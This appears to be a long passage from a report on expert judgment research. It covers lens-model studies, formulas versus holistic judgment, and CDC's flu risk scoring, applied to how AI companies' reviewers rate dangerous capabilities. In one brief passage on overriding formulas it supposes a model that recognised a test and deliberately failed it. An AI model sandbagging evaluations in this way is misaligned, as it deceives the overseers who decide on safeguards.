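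Judges also seem to do better when they work out the indicator values themselves. In tasks with more than three indicators, judges who did this had a matching of 0.80 and an achievement of 0.62, compared with 0.67 and 0.46 for judges who were given the values. Reviewers who took part in the red-teaming might therefore weigh the evidence better than executives who see a page of scores. But judges worked out the values themselves in only 27 tasks, and those tasks may have differed in other ways.

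Experts had a lower raw average for matching than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but their tasks were harder to predict and their judgments drew more on things the researchers hadn't modelled. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for both, experts and novices no longer differed in matching or achievement, though experts were more consistent. On this evidence, experience makes people more consistent but doesn't give them better weights. However, the comparison lumps together very different professions, a problem that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann set out to fix in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013).

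In the tasks with measurements before and after training, practice on about 100 cases raised achievement by 0.18 from a starting average of 0.41. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the kinds of feedback that judges received. Some were told the right answer after each case, some were told their own captured weights, and some were told how the indicators really relate to the criterion, which psychologists call task information. Only task information brought an extra improvement in the product of matching and consistency after adjustment for the judges' starting level and the type of task. The unadjusted gain was 0.35 with task information and 0.28 with no feedback. In the adjusted analysis of achievement, no type of feedback stood out.

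This is a problem for training capability evaluators. A company could easily estimate its reviewers' weights and show them the results, but that kind of feedback didn't help. To provide task information, the company would have to know how benchmark scores and red-team ratings relate to real danger, and nobody has measured that.

Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how accurate a model of the judge would be, using the product of matching and predictability. The average was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The model's advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. In the lens model equation, this difference comes from unmodelled agreement, which averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With the experts' other averages, perfect consistency would raise their achievement by about 0.09, while giving up whatever they knew beyond the listed indicators would lower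 it by about 0.06. These estimates come from the same data that produced the weights, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on new cases can really establish how good such models are.

A smaller meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009), compared achievement across fields, using 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 tasks. Average achievement was 0.42, close to the 0.44 that Karelaia and Hogarth found where judges had no chance to learn. It ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. That range is too wide for an average from other fields to predict how accurate AI capability evaluators are.

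### Experts who assess risks

Engineers who assess contaminated land do a job rather like capability evaluation: they combine several kinds of evidence to judge a danger they can't observe directly, with industry guidance on how to do it. In one experiment, 29 assessors with at least five years' experience rated the risk at 27 hypothetical housing sites. The chemical test results and whether the contamination had a route to people influenced their ratings most. The assessors disagreed considerably, and more so about sites where the evidence was contradictory. Reviewers face the same difficulty when an AI model has a high benchmark score but middling agentic results.

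Researchers also tested different accounts of how experienced land assessors decide. A weighted sum of the indicators described their decisions better than either a rule of thumb that checks a few indicators in order or a model in which assessors look for the most coherent explanation of a site. The assessors' comments suggested that they mixed approaches, giving a few key indicators the most influence but fitting them into a story about the site. Decisions generated from the industry guidance matched the experts' only moderately well.

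That moderate match shows that experienced members of a profession can depart from its written procedure. The same could happen with AI companies' safety policies, and reading the policies would not reveal it. The match doesn't show who was wrong, because nobody knew the true risk at the invented sites. The assessors may have strayed from sound guidance, or the guidance may leave out things that good assessors know.

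Brigham (2009), in *The Reliability of Threat Assessment Judgments in Experts, Human Resource Professionals, and Novices*, compared how experts, personnel staff and students judge whether a stranger is a threat. The experts were police officers, homeland security staff and former military personnel, while the personnel staff were people who make hiring and firing decisions. Everyone read descriptions of people that varied in age, gender, apparent race, accent, mannerisms, style of dress and how easily the person could conceal a weapon. Brigham predicted that the trained experts would weigh these attributes most consistently, describe their own weights most accurately and agree with one another most. The results were mixed, and the personnel staff often performed the way Brigham had expected the experts to.

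So training in threat assessment did not reliably make judgments more consistent. There was again no criterion for accuracy, so the personnel staff may have been consistently wrong. The expert group also included people from different occupations, who may have learned different habits.

Experts' decisions can be a misleading guide to how they judge risk. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), 36 family doctors judged 100 hypothetical patients twice, once for their risk of coronary heart disease and once for how likely the doctor would be to prescribe a drug that lowers blood fats. The doctors agreed more about risk than about prescribing. They prescribed only to patients they rated as high-risk, but some held back when, for example, the patient smoked. A researcher who inferred weights from the prescriptions alone might have concluded that these doctors thought smoking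 made heart disease less likely. Release decisions at AI companies could mislead researchers in the same way, because they reflect what reviewers think of the safeguards and the drawbacks of delay as well as how dangerous they think the model is. Researchers studying capability evaluators would need to ask them about danger separately.

### Whether experts know their own weights

Psychologists call the ability to report one's own weights accurately self-insight, and they measure it by comparing stated weights with captured ones. The two match only partly, and how closely depends on how researchers measure them. This conclusion goes back to a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein and to *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). A company that just asks experts for their weights may therefore get inaccurate answers.

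Harries found the same partial match among family doctors. They had 12 or 13 pieces of information about each patient, but on average only four had a detectable influence on a doctor's judgments. Some weak influences probably went undetected, because a piece of information counted only if its weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. The doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain items. Their stated weights also agreed with one another more than their captured weights did, so doctors who described their prescribing in similar ways were prescribing differently. A review group at an AI company could likewise agree on how much red-teaming should count and still disagree about a particular model.

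Harries's explanation for the overrating was that people may remember what they paid attention to and assume it made a difference. In another experiment, 30 doctors chose which items to uncover before each decision. Their stated weights reflected what they chose to uncover more than what affected their decisions. Similarly, an evaluator who spent two days reading red-team transcripts might sincerely report that the transcripts were decisive, even if the benchmark score alone would predict the verdict.

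A poor match between stated and captured weights doesn't prove poor self-insight, however. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the comparison depends on two reconstructions, the statistician's from the verdicts and the judge's in words, and that either can be wrong. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, researchers asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own policies from a set. The doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had calculated from their decisions. If people can't recognise even their own statements, their failure to recognise a captured policy is weak evidence that the policy is inaccurate.

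*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) found a similar problem among people who rate AI systems. It used data from 1,396 people who had scored how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative, and who then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The researchers measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed qualities, and the other five were things the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting.

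The features that participants were not asked about were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as the stand-ins were. People who said they cared more about a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on its stand-in, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The same people therefore seem to have some self-insight or to lack it depending on how researchers measure the indicator, which is Rakow's point. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities, since participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

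Chen and colleagues also had trouble estimating each person's weights, because half the participants had six conversations or fewer. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone has in common improved them by 1.11 points. The participants were members of the public rating ordinary answers, but biologists who rate a model's help with a weapon are also reading text, and its length and polish might influence them without their noticing.

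### Objections to the method

Many policy-capturing studies use invented cases that judges read on paper or on a screen. Kaufmann and colleagues regret that researchers often cite Brunswik without adopting representative design, which requires the cases in a study to resemble the ones people really face. In the working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, 62% of the laboratory tasks had indicators that didn't overlap at all, while every field task had some overlap. Average achievement was still about the same, at 0.56 in the laboratory and 0.52 in the field, which is somewhat reassuring. But when the indicators overlapped heavily, achievement was 0.61 in the field and only 0.36 in the laboratory, though just seven laboratory tasks were of that kind.

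Researchers construct cases with uncorrelated indicators because correlation makes it hard to tell from a regression which indicator a judge is following. With four indicators that all correlate at 0.8, the margin of error on each weight is almost double what it would be if they were uncorrelated. But a set of cases without any correlation would include AI models unlike any that evaluators have seen, with superb knowledge of biology and no practical skill. Correlation is less of a problem if the aim is to find damaging errors, because when indicators correlate heavily, the weights have less effect on the judgments.

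A more serious objection, which Karelaia and Hogarth concede, is that the regression fits a weighted sum whether or not the judge uses one. A judge may rely on different indicators in different cases, and a single set of weights can't represent that.

A weighted sum can fit an evaluator's ratings well even when the evaluator uses a different kind of rule. Suppose an evaluator rates each AI model by the higher of two uncorrelated scores and never makes a mistake. If the scores follow a bell curve, the regression would report equal weights, and the weighted sum would have a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, slightly higher than the average judge's in the meta-analysis. A researcher who treats that correlation as a measure of consistency might conclude that the evaluator is a little erratic, when the evaluator is perfectly reliable.

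Researchers can partly address this problem by showing a judge some of the same cases twice, as Harries did, because someone who applies a rule perfectly will give the same answer both times. They can also fit other kinds of rule and see which does best. For the land assessors, a weighted sum did best. Harries considered whether linear modelling had created the apparent gap between the doctors' stated and captured weights, and rejected that explanation. A weighted sum was therefore a fair description of these groups' judgments, though this doesn't prove that experts add up weighted scores in their heads.

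### Wrong weights or inconsistency

The lens model measures everything by correlation, so it ignores errors in the overall level of a judgment. Error Parsing, a newer method, measures the same faults in the units of the judgment, such as dollars. It compares two formulas, one with the best weights for predicting the criterion and one with the judge's captured weights. The weighting error is the average gap between the two formulas' predictions, and the inconsistency is the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the predictions of the judge's formula.

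Two methods of analyzing the same estimates can disagree about whether poor weighting or inconsistency is the larger problem. In a test with 109 online participants, people estimated the prices of 25 used cars from two indicators. Under Error Parsing, the weighting error was $3,638 and the inconsistency was $1,530. Under the lens model, the loss was 0.10 from poor weighting and 0.38 from inconsistency, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is total. The methods disagreed in the same direction when participants used two indicators to estimate how many runs baseball pitchers had allowed.

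Much of this disagreement may come from what Error Parsing counts as weighting. Under its definition, someone who weighs a car's age and mileage perfectly but always guesses $3,000 too high has a weighting error of $3,000. For a capability evaluator, that kind of mistake is like a misplaced cut-off, which can be fixed by moving the cut-off. Stewart and Lusk's 1994 extension of the lens model has separate terms for judgments that are too high or low on average and for judgments that are too spread out or too bunched. The lens model's matching index is the better guide to whether people give indicators the wrong relative importance.

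The averages from Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper give a rough answer to that question. The table applies the multipliers 1/G and 1/Rs to the linear part of achievement. Indicators that predicted the criterion perfectly would multiply it by 1/Re, although some of the gap between Re and 1 is due to chance that no test could remove.

| Tasks | Gain from correct weights | Gain from perfect consistency | Gain from perfect indicators |
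|---|---|---|---|
| All, using medians | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| All, using averages | 23% | 25% | 27% |
| Two indicators | 14% | 27% | 27% |
| More than three indicators | 41% | 23% | 27% |
| Experts | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| No chance to learn | 43% | 30% | 39% |

In the typical task, inconsistency reduces accuracy about twice as much as wrong weights do. Wrong weights do more harm than inconsistency in tasks with many indicators, expert judges or no chance to learn, and capability evaluation has all three features. The published article reports an even lower average matching of 0.63 for tasks without learning, with a consistency of 0.80. The idea that AI evaluators look at the right factors but weigh them wrongly is therefore more plausible than the typical lens-model study would suggest.

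However, some of the apparent weighting error comes from random error in the two regressions, which makes a judge's weights look less like the correct ones than they are. Suppose a judge has the right weights for five indicators, and both the judge's true consistency and the true predictability are 0.6. With 25 cases, the measured matching would be about 0.73 instead of 1, and the measured consistency would be about 0.70. With 110 cases, the average in the studies of experts, the measured matching would be about 0.93. Random error could therefore explain a good part of the low matching in the smaller studies, but probably not most of the gap for experts. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the estimates of the lens model's components.

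Nobody yet knows what share of experts err mainly because their weights are wrong. Few of the original papers reported results for each judge, so Karelaia and Hogarth had to use the average for each task. An average matching of 0.68 could mean that most experts have mediocre weights, or that many have excellent weights and a few have terrible ones. If all of a company's reviewers were mediocre, averaging their verdicts would help a lot if their mistakes differed, but little if they all made the same mistake.

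## Comparisons of formulas with holistic expert judgment

Researchers can test whether a formula does better than experts by giving both the same cases and scoring their predictions against what later happened. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, gathered about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. They dealt with outcomes such as whether a released prisoner stayed out of jail, and the experts didn't beat the formula in any of them. In 1966 Sawyer added studies in which the experts had information the formula lacked, such as an interview, and the experts still had no advantage.

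### Results of the head-to-head studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. A formula is therefore the safer choice, but an organisation that replaced its experts with one would often see little change in accuracy.

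*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admission, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organisations and, with one possible exception, could see everything that went into the formula. The table gives correlations with later outcomes. Weights fitted to one group of people work less well on the next, so the fourth column is a conservative estimate for new applicants. The third column is closer to what an organisation could reach by refining its weights over the years.

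| Outcome | Samples | Formula, weights refined | Formula, new applicants | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Training performance | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Before these corrections, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

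Holistic judgment still seems to predict less accurately than a formula when a group discusses the case. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count case conferences as part of the holistic method, and four of the samples in Kuncel and colleagues' data compared a group's verdict with a formula. The formula was more accurate in all four. In two of them, which followed the same 141 people, the formula used equal weights. It correlated at 0.28 with both job performance and training performance, while the group's verdicts correlated at 0.16 and 0.11, respectively. This matters for AI companies because their review groups also reach verdicts through discussion.

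Kuncel and colleagues could study outcomes only for people who were hired or admitted. They expect that this made the measured gap between formulas and experts too small, but it could also have made it too large. If a committee admits applicants based on its own ratings, the people admitted differ less on those ratings than on the formula's scores, which lowers the committee's correlation with outcomes more than the formula's. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because in one of the studies psychology students did worse than the formula at predicting the grades of people they had played no part in admitting.

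Most of these comparisons are decades old. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated a more recent experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. They found the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other data sets. The gap was especially wide when people did not learn the right answer after each case, and the algorithms also did better when there were more risk factors to consider. Capability evaluators work with many indicators and almost no feedback. They are not laypeople, but the earlier lens-model studies gave little reason to think that expertise improves how people weigh indicators.

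### Fitted, copied and equal weights

When a formula outperforms expert judgment, the meaning of the result depends on where the formula's weights came from. Fitted weights come from a regression on measured outcomes. Copied weights are inferred from a judge's own judgments, as in a model of the judge. With equal weights, the formula adds up the standardised scores.

AI companies lack the measured outcomes that fitted weights require. They could copy a reviewer's weights without outcomes, but would need dozens of verdicts from that reviewer. Equal weights require neither, only enough tested models to standardise the scores.

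Dawes compares the three in five tasks. The result for random weights is an average over 10,000 formulas whose weights had the right sign but an arbitrary size.

| Task | Judges | Copied weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
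| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights predicted more accurately than the judges and the copied weights in every case. Fitted weights did better than equal weights only in the first row, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 indicators. For the student grades, they had 90 students and ten indicators, too few students to estimate good weights. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, but a plain sum of the features came very close to that value.

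The 0.19 for faculty ratings is imprecise. It comes from an admissions committee's scores for only 23 students, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56. The sample was this small because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

The results with random weights cast doubt on the idea that a model of the judge captures valuable expertise. If weights of arbitrary size do as well as an expert's, the expert has contributed the choice of indicators and their direction, but little about their relative importance. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already reported that random formulas beat real judges.

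#### How much a model of the judge gains

The first row of the table comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula did better than the psychologist it was based on in 86% of the pairs. When Goldberg built the formulas from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still did better 72% of the time.

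These wins were frequent but small, with the average correlation rising only from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised it to 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average lowered it slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a formula would remove. The rise from 0.28 to 0.35 implies that any two psychologists' ratings correlated at about 0.63. If so, averaging two psychologists' ratings would give about 0.31, as good as the typical formula. A company with several qualified reviewers could therefore get the benefit of a model of the judge by averaging their independent ratings.

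Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled the results for 52 tasks and 1,110 such formulas, leaving out studies in which judges could learn from feedback. On average the formula's correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher than the judge's. The gain by field was:

| Field | All judges | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 0.02 | 0.02 |
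| Education | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All fields | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The differences between fields nearly disappear among experts. Psychology's lead depends on one study of eight students. Without that study, its average falls from 0.14 to 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the studies do not show that experts gain anything. Karelaia and Hogarth's estimate for experts was also close to zero.

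Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of 0.23, for the 44 tasks that had enough information to correct for flaws in the studies. The method comes from Kaufmann and colleagues. It assumes that unreliable measurement makes matching look worse than it is:

observed G = true G × √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the criterion)

If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed matching of 0.68 becomes 0.85. (The full correction also allows for cases that vary too little.) Adjusting for a badly measured outcome is reasonable, but adjusting for an unreliable judge is harder to defend here, because matching compares two formulas, and random error in the judge's ratings mostly averages out of a formula when there are many cases. The correction may therefore count the formula's consistency twice. It also raises the figure for medicine from 0.01 to 0.35, the largest gain of any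 field, and makes experts appear to benefit more than novices instead of less. A company deciding whether to copy its reviewers' weights should expect results closer to the uncorrected figures.

Whether experts or models of their judgments predict better can depend on how researchers scale the indicators. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right and their models got 72%, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models. Many of the ratios were heavily skewed, with a few extreme values, so Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models. After that, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers. According to Dawes, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80% right, more than either the officers or their models. AI benchmark scores that cluster near 100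 are also skewed, so a formula that uses them without rescaling could be less accurate than experts.

#### Equal weights in practice

Equal weights are the most relevant of the three for AI companies. Eight of Kuncel and colleagues' 25 samples used an equally weighted formula, and it predicted the outcome better than the experts in all eight. The formulas' correlations with the outcome averaged about 0.33, compared with about 0.23 for the experts, and the difference ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. Some of the eight samples come from the same people measured on two outcomes, so they are not eight independent tests. The formulas' advantage did not come from fitted weights, and Kuncel and colleagues excluded studies that had picked the indicators by checking which ones predicted the outcome.

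Whoever builds such a formula must still get the direction of each indicator right, which is easier with school grades than with AI tests.

### Experts rate, a formula combines

A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, illustrates how experts can see the right evidence and combine it badly. Hillel Einhorn had three pathologists examine biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom eventually died. The pathologists rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of the severity of the disease. Dawes reports that the correlations between the overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and that some were in the wrong direction, with worse ratings going with longer survival. But the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict how long patients lived when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

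So the pathologists had recorded useful information and then lost it in their overall judgments. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a formula with the pathologists' own weights did no better than the pathologists themselves (the difference was −0.01), so inconsistency can't have been the main problem. Their weights were wrong for predicting survival, and applying them consistently could not fix that. AI evaluators might also use the wrong weights, though this case is unusual in how little inconsistency contributed.

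However, this is one study with three judges. Einhorn asked them about severity, which isn't quite the same as survival time, while the regression was fitted to survival directly. The regression used 193 patients and nine features, or about 21 cases per feature, only just above the minimum Dawes recommends.

If the invented AI company adopted Dawes's division of labour, the six biologists would no longer give a single score for how much help they got. They would separately rate how accurate the advice was, how complete it was, whether a novice could follow it and whether the model could diagnose a failed experiment. A formula would then combine these ratings with the test scores. The weights in Einhorn's regression were estimated from 193 deaths, but the company has no comparable outcome data. It would have to use equal weights or weights agreed by a panel of experts. Either approach might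 have failed for the pathologists, particularly if they misunderstood which features were bad signs.

Denver once used the same division of labour with no outcome data. In 1974 its police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, civil liberties and minority groups objected, and each side found ballistics experts to support it. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they settled on stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all of them. The city council and the objectors accepted it. Choosing with equal weights was easy in this case because all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior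 to some other bullet. The episode is evidence that opponents can accept such a procedure, but not that using the formula led to a better choice than a committee would have made.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone with common sense would ignore its prediction. An AI company might similarly discover that a model had recognised a test and deliberately failed it, or that one red-teamer had obtained a complete and correct weapons protocol.

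The argument is sound, but whether experts should have a general power to override depends on how often they wrongly treat a case as an exception like the broken leg. The evidence on this is mostly discouraging. In follow-up work on the psychosis task, judges who had practised extensively and were shown the result of a simple formula still did worse than the formula, which added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an online research notebook, finds the same pattern in other areas and suggests that experts trust their own judgment too much and the statistics too little. In a 2009 meta-analysis of reoffending by sexual offenders, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies in which professionals could adjust a statistical risk score. In all three, the adjusted scores were less accurate.

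Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events. Some people can therefore tell when to overrule an algorithm. But the researchers could identify these judges only because they knew the outcomes and could score the overrides, and an AI company would have no such record for its reviewers.

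People are also less forgiving of a formula's mistakes than of an expert's. The simple psychosis formula correlated at 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and then dropped it because it made obvious errors. The hospital presumably went back to clinicians whose errors were more frequent but less obvious.

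### Structured professional judgment

Specialists in violence risk have developed a compromise called structured professional judgment. The HCR-20, a widely used instrument, lists 20 risk factors, such as previous violence and lack of insight. The assessor rates every factor, as in Einhorn's division of labour, but then decides without a formula whether the person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. The assessor can therefore handle broken-leg cases by letting a single alarming fact outweigh all the rest.

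Structuring expert judgment appears to improve its accuracy somewhat. In Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's meta-analysis of 118 samples, structured professional judgment predicted sexual reoffending more accurately than unstructured judgment but less accurately than statistical formulas. In some studies of general violence using the HCR-20, however, the assessor's final judgment predicted violence at least as well as the total of the 20 ratings. In both fields, a method's accuracy varies a good deal from one study to the next.

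Kaufmann and Wittmann's data include four older studies in which people predicted violence by psychiatric patients or prison inmates without such an instrument. Replacing the judges with models of their own judgments changed the correlation by between −0.01 and 0.06. Formulas fitted to outcomes have generally predicted violence better than clinicians, so the formulas' advantage in this field probably comes from better weights or better indicators, and only slightly from consistency. That would also explain how a checklist can help without a formula, because it makes every assessor consider the same well-chosen factors.

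An AI company could adopt this method immediately, since it requires neither outcome data nor agreed weights. Reviewers would rate each indicator in writing before giving a verdict. The company could later use these records to estimate the reviewers' captured weights and to compare their verdicts with an equally weighted total of their ratings.

### Changing conditions

Defenders of holistic judgment also argue that a formula goes out of date while an expert can adapt. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that this happens in hiring, where the main dimensions of a manager's job have barely changed since the 1950s. They add that moderate changes in the correct weights do little damage. If conditions did change, they argue, an organisation could put the expert's new weights into the formula, which would still beat the expert because it would apply them consistently.

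The first two replies are weaker for AI than for hiring. Kuncel and colleagues say nobody has ever seen a hiring indicator switch from a good sign to a bad one, but a benchmark score can become meaningless or misleading when models saturate the test or learn to refuse. The third reply is stronger, although the data on experts suggest that the gain from consistency alone might be tiny. Under this approach, the expert revises the formula for all models instead of overruling it for one, and has to say which indicator has changed and why. A reviewer who believes that a benchmark has saturated can remove it from the formula before the next model arrives, when nobody knows whose release the change will delay.

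### Limits on overrides

Kuncel and colleagues doubt that organisations will ever give up expert judgment, so they suggest ways to limit its influence. Experts could start from the formula's score and adjust it only within limits or by group agreement. They could also record the reason for each adjustment, so that someone can later check whether the adjustment helped. Kuncel and colleagues offer these as proposals for research, not as tested methods.

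For a capability threshold, the direction of an override matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, safeguards are justified when the chance of danger exceeds 7.7%. A reviewer who added safeguards that the formula didn't require would therefore do good even if only 10% of their warnings were right, while one who removed safeguards would do harm even if 90% of their reassurances were right, because the remaining 10% chance of danger is still above the cut-off.

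## Scoring schemes for hazards with few recorded outcomes

An AI company that scores its models with equal weights or a panel's weights can't find out whether the weights work, because the mass-casualty attacks it is concerned about haven't happened. An employer, by contrast, can check a hiring formula against how the people it scored turned out. People who deal with other hazards have set explicit weights anyway. Flu experts did so with almost no pandemics to learn from, and software engineers did so before they had good records of attacks. A 2026 list of AI security risks gave a quarter of the weight to incident records, although they were patchy.

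### How CDC scores flu viruses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool in 2010, the year after a new flu virus caused a pandemic. The tool covers flu viruses that infect animals but don't yet spread among people. Experts use it to score how likely a virus is to start spreading from person to person (emergence) and how much harm it would cause if it did (impact). The scores help officials decide, for example, which vaccines to stockpile.

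In *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, Trock, Burke and Cox (2015) describe how a panel chose ten indicators and defined a scale from 1 to 10 for each. On drug resistance, for instance, a virus scores 1 to 3 if all the approved drugs work against it, 4 to 7 if it resists only an older class, and 8 to 10 if it resists any drug in the main class. Experts score only the indicators in their own field, and nobody has to weigh all ten in their head. In *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness*, Burke and Trock (2018) report that when scores for an indicator vary widely, the organisers circulate everyone's reasons anonymously and invite the experts to reconsider.

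With no outcomes to fit weights to, CDC surveyed 29 experts for a ranking of the indicators on each question and used a formula to turn the ranks into weights. With K indicators, the one ranked k gets:

weight = (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K) / K

The top indicator of ten gets a weight of 0.2929, and the bottom one gets 0.01. These weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. The experts only had to agree on an order, which was fairly easy at the top, where 27 of the 29 called human infections "most important" for emergence. But the formula uses no information about flu, so the top indicator in any list of ten gets about 29 times the weight of the bottom one.

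CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) shows the whole calculation for a strain of H5N1 bird flu that had infected a dairy worker in Texas. Experts from six government bodies scored the strain in June 2024.

| Indicator | Average score | Emergence weight | Points | Impact weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 1.39 | 0.1429 | 0.68 |
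| Spread between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 1.35 | 0.0336 | 0.24 |
| Binding to human-type receptors | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.43 | 0.0646 | 0.19 |
| Lack of immunity in people | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 1.00 | 0.1929 | 1.76 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.59 | 0.0100 | 0.07 |
| Genetic changes | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.42 | 0.0479 | 0.31 |
| Mismatch with vaccines | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.23 | 0.0846 | 0.40 |
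| Geographic spread in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.21 | 0.0211 | 0.13 |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.14 | 0.2929 | 1.97 |
| Drug resistance | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.03 | 0.1096 | 0.37 |
| Total | | | 5.79 | | 6.12 |

Both totals fall in the "moderate" band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9. A plain average of the ten scores is 5.84, so the elaborate weights made little difference to this virus. They matter more for viruses that are dangerous in different ways:

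| Virus | Emergence | Impact | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, Vietnam, 2004 | 5.18 | 6.60 | 5.64 |
| H3N2 variant from pigs, Indiana, 2011 | 6.55 | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| H1N1 duck virus, New York, 1996 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.33 |

The pig virus spread easily between laboratory animals, while the Vietnamese virus spread poorly but caused severe disease in people with almost no immunity. With the scheme's weights, the pig virus ranks first for emergence and the Vietnamese virus ranks first for impact, but the pig virus would rank first for both if the weights were equal. The harmless-looking duck virus ranks last with any weights.

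The moderate band is too wide to be very informative. If the Texas virus's score for human infections rose from 4.75 to the maximum of 10, its emergence total would reach only 7.33, still moderate. That indicator includes how far a virus has already spread from person to person, so a virus could come close to causing a pandemic without leaving the band. CDC recalculated the Texas totals with the lowest and highest scores for two disputed indicators and found that the rating stayed moderate, but almost any such test would have had that result.

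### Tests against later events

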